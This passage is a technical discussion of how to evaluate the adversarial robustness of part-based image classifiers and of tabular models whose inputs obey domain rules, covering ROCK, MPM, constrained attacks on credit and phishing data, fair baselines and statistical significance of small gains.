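ROCK's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. On Pascal-Part-C, ROCK with PGD training scored between 40.1% and 42.5% under the four segmentation attacks at 8/255, but 29.0% under the fifth attack. The matched network scored 26.1% under PGD, so with only the first four attacks, ROCK would have seemed 14 points more robust instead of 3. ROCK's score fell further, to 26.8%, when Li and colleagues gave AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks the gradient from the strongest of the five.

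Li and colleagues made the test harder for ROCK by training it on the random-part attack, which was much weaker than the fifth attack, while the ordinary networks were trained and tested on PGD. Training ROCK on the fifth attack might have made it more robust.

However, none of the five attacks specifically targets the positions where two parts meet, although breaking a link there can remove most of a class's score. An attacker could replace m_r with a smooth estimate of whether the parts touch and use its gradient to open a gap between them. Such an attack might lower ROCK's score below 26.8%, enough to erase its small lead with PGD training.

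Li and colleagues also ran attacks that need no access to the model's gradients, including SPSA, which estimates a gradient by querying the model with small random changes to the input. Without adversarial training, ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy under SPSA at 8/255 on Pascal-Part-C, compared with 10.8% for the matched network. But AutoAttack reduced ROCK's accuracy to 5.7% at only 2/255, so SPSA overestimates its robustness at 8/255 by at least 46 points. For the matched network, the overestimate is 10.8 points. SPSA was also less effective than an attack that never queried ROCK, in which images made to fool the matched network reduced ROCK's accuracy to 29.5%. The query results are therefore weak evidence that ROCK is robust, and they suggest that its scoring step makes gradients hard to estimate.

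In the PartImageNet++ paper, Li and colleagues, including two of ROCK's designers, warn that ROCK's non-differentiable step could lead to an overestimate of its robustness. Their newer part model, MPM, drops that step.

Attacks on segmentation networks have often been too weak as well. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) attacked an adversarially trained segmentation network at 12/255. Two earlier attacks left 56.6% and 45.3% of pixels correct, while a combination of new ones left 28.1%. With the usual cross-entropy loss, pixels that are already wrong have the most influence on the gradient, so the attack does little to change those that are still right. This is a reason to doubt the strength of four of ROCK's five attacks, but it matters less for the adversarially trained models, against which the fifth attack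 was the strongest.

### A part model without the hard step

A part model can avoid the problem by learning how parts relate to classes instead of applying fixed, hand-written rules. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, also begin with a segmentation network, but pass only its output, not the image, to a tiny classifier. In one version, the classifier receives a coarse 4 × 4 map for each part, and in another it receives five numbers per part, which describe how strongly the part appears, where its centre is, and how far it extends in each direction. Gradients can pass through every step. The knowledge enters through the labels and the architecture.

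The training loss combines classification and segmentation on the same attacked image x*:

$$L = (1-c)\,L_{\text{cls}}(x^*, y) + c\,L_{\text{seg}}(x^*, M)$$

Here y is the correct class, M is the correct map of the parts, and c is the weight on the part labels. The attack that produces x* maximises only the classification loss, so this is a version of the shared-attack objective with part labels in place of a rule penalty.

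The baseline was a ResNet-50 of similar size. Sitawarin and colleagues gave both types of model the same search over learning rates and weight decay, then tuned c for the part models. They chose to report a part model with about the same robust accuracy as the baseline, so the benefit of parts appears mostly as higher clean accuracy. The table gives results in percent for the 4 × 4 version, trained with PGD and attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. The other version did about as well.

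| Dataset | ResNet-50, clean | Part model, clean | ResNet-50, robust | Part model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet, 11 classes | 74.7 | 85.6 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| Cityscapes, people or vehicles | 79.5 | 94.8 | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| PASCAL-Part, 5 classes | 47.1 | 49.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 |

Sitawarin and colleagues also varied β in TRADES to trace the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The next table pairs Part-ImageNet models that have nearly equal clean accuracy.

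| Clean accuracy | ResNet-50, robust | Part model, robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 91% | 7.7 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| 88.7% | 18.2 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| About 85% | 27.5 | 37.2 | 9.7 |
| 83.4% | 31.2 | 38.0 | 6.8 |

Parts help most when the defender wants to keep clean accuracy high. They raise the highest achievable robust accuracy only slightly, from 37.7% for ResNet-50 to about 40% for the part model.

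### Testing the differentiable model

These scores are more reliable than ROCK's because AutoAttack can use the model's true gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues also checked for gradient masking and found no sign of it. On Part-ImageNet, the part model's accuracy fell from 39.4% at a perturbation size of 8/255 to 1.1% at 32/255. RayS, a gradient-free attack, was much weaker and left accuracy at 71.0% at 8/255.

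They then tried to fool the segmentation network. Adding the segmentation loss to PGD's objective weakened the attack, and giving that loss more weight weakened it further. Attacking the segmentation first and the class afterwards sometimes beat PGD slightly, but never beat AutoAttack. ROCK's results with adversarial training are consistent with this, since its strongest attack also targeted the final score.

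In the examples Sitawarin and colleagues show, successful attacks gave most of the object's pixels the wrong class but left the shapes of the parts largely correct. ROCK's rules would probably accept many such images, because the parts would still touch in the right places.

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained both types of model without adversarial training. On Part-ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the part model then both scored 0.0% under attack at 8/255. The part model's segmentation was as easy to attack as a classifier, so part labels alone gave no protection at this budget. With adversarial training, the part model scored 39.4% and ResNet-50 scored 37.7%, so the interaction is +1.7 points.

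This small positive value does not show that the two methods strengthen each other. Both ordinary models score zero, so the interaction equals the gain on the adversarially trained model. At a budget of 1/255, where ROCK's parts and rules gave an ordinary network 19.4 points, the interaction might well be negative. The rules of Gürel and colleagues added 28.63 points to an ordinary road-sign network at 8/255, but their attack did not target the detectors. Here the attack covered the whole model, and the ordinary network gained nothing.

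### Where the gain in clean accuracy comes from

Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same part model on Part-ImageNet without segmentation labels to separate the effect of the labels from that of the architecture. All the models in the table had PGD adversarial training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part architecture, class labels only | 76.9% | 39.6% |
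| Part architecture, outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Part architecture, part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The small gain in robust accuracy comes from the architecture. The part labels add 8.7 points of clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Outlines of whole objects provide 6.6 of those points, so most of the benefit comes from labelling where the object is, and labelling its parts adds only about 2 points.

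### Corrupted and altered images

Parts also helped on images that no attacker had changed. Sitawarin and colleagues tested models without adversarial training on three altered versions of Part-ImageNet. On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, the part model was 85.5% accurate, compared with 82.3% for ResNet-50. It also did better when the background came from another class (65.1% compared with 58.6%) and when the object had a misleading texture (44.7% compared with 40.6%). Adversarial training did not improve any of these results, but among adversarially trained models, those with parts still did better at almost every level of clean accuracy.

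Li and colleagues tested ROCK and the matched network on 15 corruptions, both with and without adversarial training. This gives a complete four-cell comparison on PartImageNet-C:

| Images | Neither | Parts and rules | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 38.2% | 40.4% | 29.1% | 30.6% |
| Fog | 28.2% | 32.7% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Changed contrast | 18.9% | 22.6% | 4.4% | 4.7% |

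Parts and rules added 2.2 points to the ordinary network and 1.5 to the adversarially trained one, an interaction of −0.7. They recovered almost none of the accuracy that adversarial training lost on fog and changed contrast, whereas on road signs, rules had recovered much of the loss on changed contrast. A likely reason for the difference is that the road-sign detectors were separate networks with ordinary training, while all of ROCK's parts come from a single adversarially trained network.

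## What besides the attacker must be held equal?

Two models tested against the same attack can differ in more than their use of rules or adversarial training. One may have been trained on extra labels or images, rely on other trained networks, be larger, or have been tuned more carefully. Any of these differences can change robust accuracy as much as domain knowledge does.

| Advantage | Who usually has it | How to remove it |
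|---|---|---|
| Extra labels | Knowledge | Give the baseline the same labels without the rules, or the extra images that the labelling effort could have paid for |
| Helper networks and their pretraining | Knowledge | Give the baseline as many networks, with the same starting weights |
| Extra or synthetic images | Adversarial training | Train every model on the same images |
| Number of weights | Either | Match the totals, counting every network that runs on a new input |
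| Computation | Adversarial training is slower to train, and rules are often slower to run | Report both costs and compare models at equal cost |
| Tuning | The method that the researchers invented | Allow each model the same number of trials, judged on images outside the test set |

### Networks and images

The road-sign system of Gürel and colleagues used 19 networks, while the adversarially trained baseline used one. A group of networks without rules would be a fairer baseline. The later *CARE* experiments included such a group, and it did nearly as well as the system with rules at the two smaller attack budgets.

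Adversarial training more often has the advantage on image tasks, and synthetic images can hide a further one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a set of a million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The set's creators filtered it with a model trained on 940 million other images, so a classifier trained on the set benefits indirectly from those images too. A fair comparison must also match the quality of the image generator as well as the number of synthetic images, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that better generators give more robust classifiers.

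Synthetic images can leak test data into training. In the PartImageNet++ paper, Li and colleagues compared their part model, MPM, with a network trained on a million synthetic images for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The image generator had been trained on ImageNet's whole training set, which includes Tiny-ImageNet's validation images. When they retested the rival on ImageNet's own validation images, its clean accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.6%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 31.3% to 28.4%. MPM's robust accuracy was 28.5%, so the rival's clear lead became a tie. Some of the rival's drop may have come from harder test images rather than from the leak. The rival also needed about five times as much computation per image, but it used images of 64 × 64 pixels, while MPM used 224 × 224.

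One solution is to ban outside data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) does this for more than twenty versions of adversarial training and gives them all the same architecture and training schedule. A ban is harder to apply to knowledge constraints, because a rule or a part label is itself outside information. Banning synthetic images but allowing part labels would favour the part model. A researcher can instead run two comparisons, one in which the rules are the only outside information allowed, and one in which each side has the same budget for whatever helps it most.

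### Computation and tuning

Adversarial training does not always need the many attack steps that make it slow. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 with PGD in 7,027 seconds and got 50.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A one-step method, LIET, took 2,605 seconds and got 49.99%. Anyone who claims that rules take less compute than adversarial training should compare them with methods like LIET.

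Tuning is easier to overlook. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings in 21 papers and found that training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the data. The papers also used three values of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. In Pang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, a small change in weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average from training, matters about as much. In Pan and Yao's results, PGD training scored 44.33% without it and 50.49% with it.

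Experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues show how to separate the effect of tuning from that of the method. They tried six combinations of learning rate (the size of each update) and weight decay on both ResNet-50 and their part model, which are nearly equal in size (25.6 and 26.7 million weights). The table gives robust accuracy in percent on Part-ImageNet under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | ResNet-50 | Part model | Lead |
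|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 36.5 | 39.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 3.1 |

ResNet-50's score varies by 5.7 points across the six settings, about twice the part model's typical lead. With an untuned baseline, the part model could appear to lead by as much as 7.9 points, while an untuned part model could appear to trail by 2.6. But the part model leads under all six settings, which is better evidence than a single pair of scores.

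Researchers can also handicap their own method on purpose. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, uses one fixed set of settings for its own method but allows adjustments for the baselines. A win under these conditions is convincing, but a loss might only reflect the handicap. For a four-cell comparison, it is better to put equal effort into tuning each cell.

### MPM on the whole of ImageNet

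Li and colleagues controlled for several of these advantages when they tested part knowledge on ImageNet. To label the parts in the 100,000 images of PartImageNet++, the team reused 90 categories from an older dataset. The other 910 took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours, or roughly five minutes per finished image. If naming the object in a photograph takes ten seconds, the annotators could have added class labels to 2.9 million more photographs in that time, over twice the size of ImageNet's training set. Sitawarin and colleagues call it an open question whether richer labels or more images are the cheaper way to gain robustness.

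The annotated images make up less than 8% of the training set. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network on them and used its outlines of the parts in the remaining images as labels, known as pseudo-labels. They then used each image's known category to filter out impossible parts, such as a radio's button on a cat.

MPM is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small side layers that predict a map of the parts from the network's internal features, at three resolutions. Its training loss adds the errors in these maps to the classification loss, in the same shared-attack form that Sitawarin and colleagues used. After training, Li and colleagues remove the side layers, which hold about 4.5 million weights. The remaining network has the same size and structure as the baseline and takes the same compute to run.

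The baseline was a ResNet-50 with the same starting weights and training recipe, which Li and colleagues had improved to make the baseline a strong competitor. They trained both networks against a two-step attack at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, using AutoAttack for the robust scores. The earlier network is the published ResNet-50 with the best average, and the L1 distance is the sum of all the changes to the image.

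| Test | Best earlier network | Tuned baseline | MPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| L1, 75 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| L2, 2 | 16.5 | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Average of the four attacks | 17.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 |

MPM's average is 3.7 points higher than the best earlier network's. The better training recipe accounts for 2.2 of those points and part knowledge for the other 1.5. Without the tuned baseline, part knowledge would have seemed more than twice as useful as it was.

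The gain from parts also depended on the labels and the network design. When Li and colleagues used only the human-made part labels, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 33.0%, compared with 38.1% for the baseline, perhaps because the network overfitted to the annotated images. The pseudo-labels, and therefore the helper network, were essential. Predicting parts at only one or two resolutions gave 36.9% and 37.1%, and removing the connections that pass information from coarse maps to fine ones also put accuracy below the baseline. A two-stage model like that of Sitawarin and colleagues reached 38.7%, but with 60.9 million weights.

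Li and colleagues therefore had five part-based designs to choose from but only one baseline design. If they chose the final design by its score on the test images, the 39.1% is slightly too high.

The paper does not report accuracy under attack for parts without adversarial training, so the interaction cannot be calculated from its robust scores. It does report all four combinations on four sets of unusual images, such as sketches, with no attacker. Average accuracy was 23.3% with neither method, 23.6% with parts, 24.6% with adversarial training and 25.2% with both. The interaction is only +0.3 points, and the ordinary networks had a different training schedule.

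### Is a gain of one point real?

At 4/255, the budget used in training, MPM classified 39.1% of 10,000 test images correctly and the baseline 38.1%. Another sample of 10,000 images would give slightly different scores. If each model had its own independent sample, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.381\times 0.619+0.391\times 0.609}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0069$$

or 0.69 points. The gain is then about 1.45 standard errors. Two equally robust models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, so the result falls short of the usual 5% threshold.

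The same calculation gives 2.1 standard errors at 8/255, 3.7 for L1 and 4.5 for L2. So the evidence for MPM is stronger against the two kinds of attack that its training did not include than against the one it did.

However, the two models did not have independent samples. They faced the same images, and many of those are easy for both or hard for both. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses only the images on which the models disagree:

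$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here b is the number of images that only MPM gets right, and c is the number that only the baseline gets right. For robust accuracy, a model gets an image right if none of the attacks run from that image succeeds. MPM got 100 more images right than the baseline, so b − c = 100, but the paper does not give b and c separately. The table shows how much their separate values matter.

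| Images on which the models disagree | Only MPM right | Only baseline right | χ² | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 10.0 | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 4,740 | 2,420 | 2,320 | 2.1 | 15% |

The last row shows the result for independent models, which matches the earlier calculation. The gain passes the 5% threshold if the models disagree on fewer than about 2,600 images. That seems likely for two networks with the same structure, starting weights and recipe, but checking it requires both models' results on each image. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, could not run the test on one of its datasets because an earlier experiment had saved only the totals.

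A paired test still compares only two finished networks. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, that depend on a starting number called the seed, and either network could score differently with another seed. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.15 points for PGD training with weight averaging, but 5.33 and 25.27 for two methods that need less computation. If MPM and its baseline each have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.2 points, but with a standard deviation of 0.7 they would differ by a full point. A one-point gain is convincing in the first case and could be luck in the second. Li and colleagues report only one score per model, so readers can't tell which case applies.

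*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied how much the robustness a verifier can prove varies between seeds. For networks that read handwritten digits, it found strong evidence that the standard deviation across seeds was greater than 9.85 points, the largest improvement in any paper it surveyed. None of those papers gave confidence intervals.

Three runs per method are too few for some tests to detect anything. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* pairs the runs by seed and notes that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs. The minimum halves with each extra pair, so the test needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05. Noisy results need more runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) estimated by simulation how often its own test would detect a worst-case result 1.5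 times as large as another, and got 33% with five runs per method, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

An interaction is even harder to measure because it includes the random variation of four models instead of two. If all four vary equally and independently, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single gain takes twice as many runs of each model. Pairing helps here too. A researcher can score each model 1 or 0 on each image, compute the interaction from those four scores, and use the values from all images to calculate the average interaction and its standard error.

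### Does the gain come from the knowledge?

Even a real gain may come from something other than the domain knowledge. Extra outputs and loss terms change how a network learns, whether or not they contain anything true about the domain. Several controls can separate these effects, but only some have been run on adversarially trained networks.

| Control | What it tests | Who ran it | With adversarial training? |
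|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, no part labels | Labels or architecture | Sitawarin and colleagues | Yes |
| Outlines of whole objects | Parts or location | Sitawarin and colleagues; Li and colleagues (MPM) | Yes |
| Boxes or centre points for parts | Exact shape or rough position | Sitawarin and colleagues | Yes |
| Same labels, no rules | Rules or labels | Li and colleagues (ROCK) | No |
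| Missing or partly false rules | Tolerance of errors in the rules | Melacci and colleagues | No |
| Fully shuffled rules | True content or extra structure | Apparently nobody | – |

For MPM, Li and colleagues replaced the part outlines with outlines of whole objects. Robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 39.1% to 37.3%, below the 38.1% of the baseline without outlines. Averaged over that attack and the L1 and L2 attacks, the baseline scored 21.6%, whole objects 22.3% and parts 23.2%. Dividing the object into parts provided a little over half of this average gain over the baseline.

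Sitawarin and colleagues found less benefit from detail. On Part-ImageNet, they replaced the part outlines with rectangular boxes, and then with only the centre point of each part. Robust accuracy was 39.7% with either replacement and 39.4% with full outlines, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% with outlines to 84.1% with boxes and 82.6% with centre points. Boxes and centre points are much faster to draw, so a defender who cares mainly about robustness might not need outlines. On PASCAL-Part, however, boxes lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

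A control with shuffled rules would be the most direct test of whether the content of a rule matters. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) uses such a control outside robustness research, to test whether a model has learned an invented rule of arithmetic. The rule adds 18 or 9 to a sum depending on which number comes first, and the control shuffles the rule's answers among the questions. This keeps the range of answers the same but leaves no rule to learn, so the model's score on the control shows what it can achieve through chance and memory.

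A control for robustness needs more care. Changing "a stop sign is an octagon" to "a stop sign is a circle" would contradict the training labels, which alone might make the model do worse. Renaming every "head" as "tail" would change nothing, because a network treats part names as arbitrary numbers.

For a cleaner test, a researcher could replace CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes, such as fish, with random groups of the same size. Rules based on the random groups would be just as numerous and just as consistent with the labels, but they would contain no knowledge about the world. If they protected an adversarially trained network as well as the real groups did, the benefit would come from redundant outputs that the attacker has to keep consistent. Random groups might even work better, because an attack that turns a shark into another fish doesn't have to change the real group but would usually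 have to change the random one.

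## What changes when domain rules limit the attacker?

The rules so far have mostly described what a model should output. In loan applications, network traffic and software files, rules usually limit the attacker instead, by fixing which records can exist and which fields an outsider can change. (One exception is a malware classifier designed so that adding content to a file can never make it look safer.)

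### A loan example

For an amount A, a monthly interest rate r and t equal monthly payments, the instalment is

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{A\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332 over 36 months. If the applicant changes the term to 60 months, the instalment must fall to $222.

Suppose a model computes a risk score as instalment/100 + term/20 and rejects any application that scores above 4.5.

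| Application | Instalment | Term | Score | Obeys the formula | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $332 | 36 | 5.12 | Yes | Reject |
| Only the instalment changed | $222 | 36 | 4.02 | No | Accept |
| Term changed, instalment follows | $222 | 60 | 5.22 | Yes | Reject |
| Amount lowered to $8,000 | $266 | 36 | 4.46 | Yes | Accept |

Changing only the instalment fools the model, but no real loan has those terms. Extending the term to match makes the record valid and raises the score above its original value. An attacker who knows the formula would search among valid records from the start and could find the last one. (Someone who borrows less may really be a better risk, so it is debatable whether the model is wrong to accept. Researchers generally assume that a change within the budget leaves the correct label as it was.)

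Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, distinguish four types of rule. A rule can fix a field that the attacker cannot change, set limits on a value, require a type such as a whole number, or relate several fields, as the instalment formula does. The attacker's options are then

$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta \text{ satisfies every rule}\}$$

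Adding a rule can remove changes from the set the attacker may make, but never add any. A perfect attacker therefore does no better with rules than without them. Real attacks are imperfect, so they can succeed more often with rules than without, and when they do, the search without rules was too weak.

### Learning the rules from data

Writing out every rule by hand is slow. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned them from two datasets, one of network connections and one of phishing and legitimate websites. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. If the data for two yes-or-no fields contain only "no, no" and "yes, yes", the remaining rules require the two fields to agree. On the network data, the method learned 5,330 rules, including one that a rejected connection carries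 no data.

Rules learned from data can forbid a combination of values that is possible but missing from that data. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from the training records alone, 1.7% of the real network records and 0.45% of the websites in the test data broke them. A system that enforced these rules would reject those examples even with no attacker present.

Sheatsley and colleagues attacked ordinary networks with PGD and found that up to 82% of the attacked records broke the rules. They used a logic solver to try to repair each invalid record by changing up to a fifth of its fields, or two fields in these datasets. Enforcing the rules this way restored 34% of the model's accuracy on the phishing data.

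Much of that gain may come from the repair method. The solver could not repair about 40% of PGD's phishing records, and Sheatsley and colleagues counted every record that stayed invalid as correctly classified. They also designed an attack that changes the single most influential field at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke the rules, and the solver could repair nearly all of those. An attacker who plans for the rules can therefore produce valid records easily.

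### Is this a gain in the model's robustness?

The researchers got the 34% by changing which attacks count. The model itself is no more robust, because it has the same weights and gives the same answers as before. If the rule holds automatically, as when the bank computes the instalment itself, the invalid attacks were never a threat and the lower score was too pessimistic. If the attacker can submit an invalid record, a check that rejects it protects the system, but the same check would protect any other model equally well.

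In a four-cell comparison, rules about valid inputs belong in the threat model and should limit the attacker in all four cells. Applying them only to attacks on the "knowledge" model would credit that model with a restriction that also applies to attacks on the model it is compared with. The rules can still affect how much adversarial training adds, since they may rule out the attacks it protects against. Sheatsley and colleagues applied no defence to their models and left combining the rules with adversarial training to future work.

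### An attack that follows the rules

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) of Simonetto and colleagues runs two searches in turn. The first, CAPGD, adapts APGD, a PGD variant with automatic step sizes, to maximize the classification loss minus a penalty for each broken rule. For the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, a record with 12 open accounts but only 10 in total has a penalty of 2. After each step, a repair operation recomputes any field that a formula determines, such as the instalment.

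This loss can still favour records that fool the model but break the rules, and the repair step fixes only violations of rules written as formulas. CAA therefore takes every record on which CAPGD fails and passes it to a genetic search called MOEVA. This search keeps a population of candidate records, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps those that do best on three goals: fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. It needs no gradients, so it can handle rules that a gradient attack cannot.

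The genetic search matters most on CTU, a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules. CAPGD fooled none of the five networks tested there on any record. The genetic search reduced one of them, TabNet, from 96.1% accuracy to 0%. Another, RLN, kept 94.0% accuracy after the standard 100 rounds, but fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000. Stopping at 100 rounds can therefore greatly overstate robustness.

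### Adversarial training on credit data

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses CAA to score more than 200 models on five tasks: credit scoring, phishing, network attacks, malware and survival in intensive care. The attack targets only one class in each task, and an invalid record counts as a failed attack. In credit scoring, it targets bad loans, which the model should reject. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that each of five kinds of neural network rejected. The attack's L2 budget was 0.5 on rescaled fields.

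| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's score under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, close to its clean score. But it also made the model reject more applicants who would have repaid, which lowered its clean accuracy on all loans from 63.3% to 59.0%. The table doesn't show this drop because it leaves out good loans.

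STG fell from 53.6% to 12.1% after adversarial training mainly because it rejected far fewer applications. Calculated from its precision and recall, the share of all applications it rejected fell from about 42% to 8%. Attacks overturned only a slightly larger share of its correct rejections. The ordinary STG kept about 81% of them under attack (53.6 out of 66.4), and the adversarially trained one kept about 78% (12.1 out of 15.6). The adversarially trained model could still rank risky loans above safe ones almost as well as before, so a different threshold might have recovered much of the loss.

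One adversarially trained TabNet in the benchmark, which also used synthetic data, failed in the opposite way. It rejected every application and so scored 100% with and without an attack. Any report of scores on a single class therefore needs to include the error rate on the other class.

### How ignoring the rules changes the ranking

Simonetto and colleagues also ran the attack without the domain rules, still counting invalid records as failed attacks. On the credit data, this attack did not lower the accuracy of any of the five ordinary networks. A researcher who used only this test would have reported a robust accuracy of 69.5% for the ordinary TabTransformer instead of 7.9%.

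The phishing results show that the choice of attack can reverse a conclusion about adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of phishing addresses each network still caught.

| Network | Rules ignored, ordinary | Rules ignored, adversarial training | Rules followed, ordinary | Rules followed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1 | 56.6 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| TabTransformer | 82.5 | 57.8 | 8.9 | 56.7 |
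| STG | 59.6 | 90.3 | 58.0 | 90.0 |
| VIME | 53.3 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| TabNet | 29.9 | 91.9 | 11.0 | 91.8 |

Under the attack that ignores the rules, RLN is the most robust ordinary network, and adversarial training seems to lower its robustness by 33 points. When the attack follows the rules, RLN is the second least robust, and adversarial training raises its robustness by 45 points. One possible explanation is that the attack that ignores the rules easily found invalid records that fooled the ordinary RLN, then stopped searching. The adversarially trained RLN may have resisted those records, so the attack searched longer and found valid ones.

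TabNet's 91.8% calls for the same caution as its score on the credit data, because the adversarially trained model flagged 99.4% of phishing addresses but also about 59% of legitimate ones.

### Filtering attacks afterwards is not enough

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness on fraud and credit data depends on the evaluation protocol as well as the model. They used CAPGD's gradient search to attack the same small neural networks under several protocols. The table gives the average number of valid records that changed the model's prediction, on a credit dataset and on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments.

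| Protocol | Credit | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack ignores the rules, filter removes invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Attack restores the main rules after each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Same, but only fields under the attacker's control can change | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Filtering out altered records that break the domain rules makes the credit model look almost perfectly safe, with fewer than four successful attacks among about 27,000 test loans. More than 2,000 succeed when the attack corrects the instalment as it runs, so that it always matches the amount, rate and term. The low count after filtering therefore mostly reflects how bad an attack that ignores the rules is at producing valid records.

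The number of valid records that changed the model's prediction rose from 2,071 to 2,832 when the fields outside the attacker's control were frozen, because freezing them also stopped the attack from breaking the remaining rules. About 2,830 records changed the prediction under each protocol, but only 73% of them were valid when the attacker could change every field. An attacker with fewer options can't do better in principle, so a better search would have found at least as many valid records without the restriction.

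On the payment data, the same restriction almost eliminated successful attacks, probably because the model relied on fields that a customer can't edit. A fair comparison therefore has to state which records are valid and which fields the attacker controls.

Filtering can also change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs no gradients, to compare a neural network with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. On the payment data, the neural network was the most robust of three models and XGBoost the least when invalid records counted. Filtering reversed the order. But the filter had removed nearly every successful attack, and the neural network's score of 0.432 was almost identical to its clean score of 0.433, so the new order mostly reflects performance without an attacker. They did not run a rule-following version of Square Attack, so neither order shows how the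 models compare against an attacker who knows the rules.

Their argument is right about published scores, but it does not make every protocol equally good. If real attackers can only submit valid records and change certain fields, the protocol that searches within those limits measures the robustness that matters in practice. The budget is still artificial, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, because a distance on rescaled fields does not measure how much money a change would cost the attacker.

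Adversarial training helped under the strictest protocol on all three datasets that had rules. Zeng and colleagues measured this with PR-AUC, which shows how well a model ranks the rare fraudulent or bad cases above the others. On the credit data, adversarial training raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the ordinary network's score of 0.308 on clean data. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller, from 0.412 to 0.453 and from 0.501 to 0.577. These scores may be too high, because the same attack, CAPGD, was used for both training and testing, with no genetic search. A crude input check, which pulled extreme values to within three standard deviations of the average, did not help on the credit data and lowered the scores on the other two.

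### Must the training attacks follow the rules too?

Training on ordinary PGD examples sometimes protects a model as well as training on attacks that follow the rules, which take longer to compute. TabTransformer's rise from 7.9% to 70.3% came from training on ordinary PGD examples, even though the test attack followed the rules.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic attacks, which take less compute, protects models against realistic ones. The realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms, altered network traffic within its rules, or edited working malware files. Training on PGD, an unrealistic attack, protected well against the realistic attack on network traffic. Unrealistic attacks gave only limited protection for text and none for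 malware, and generating more of them did not solve the problem.

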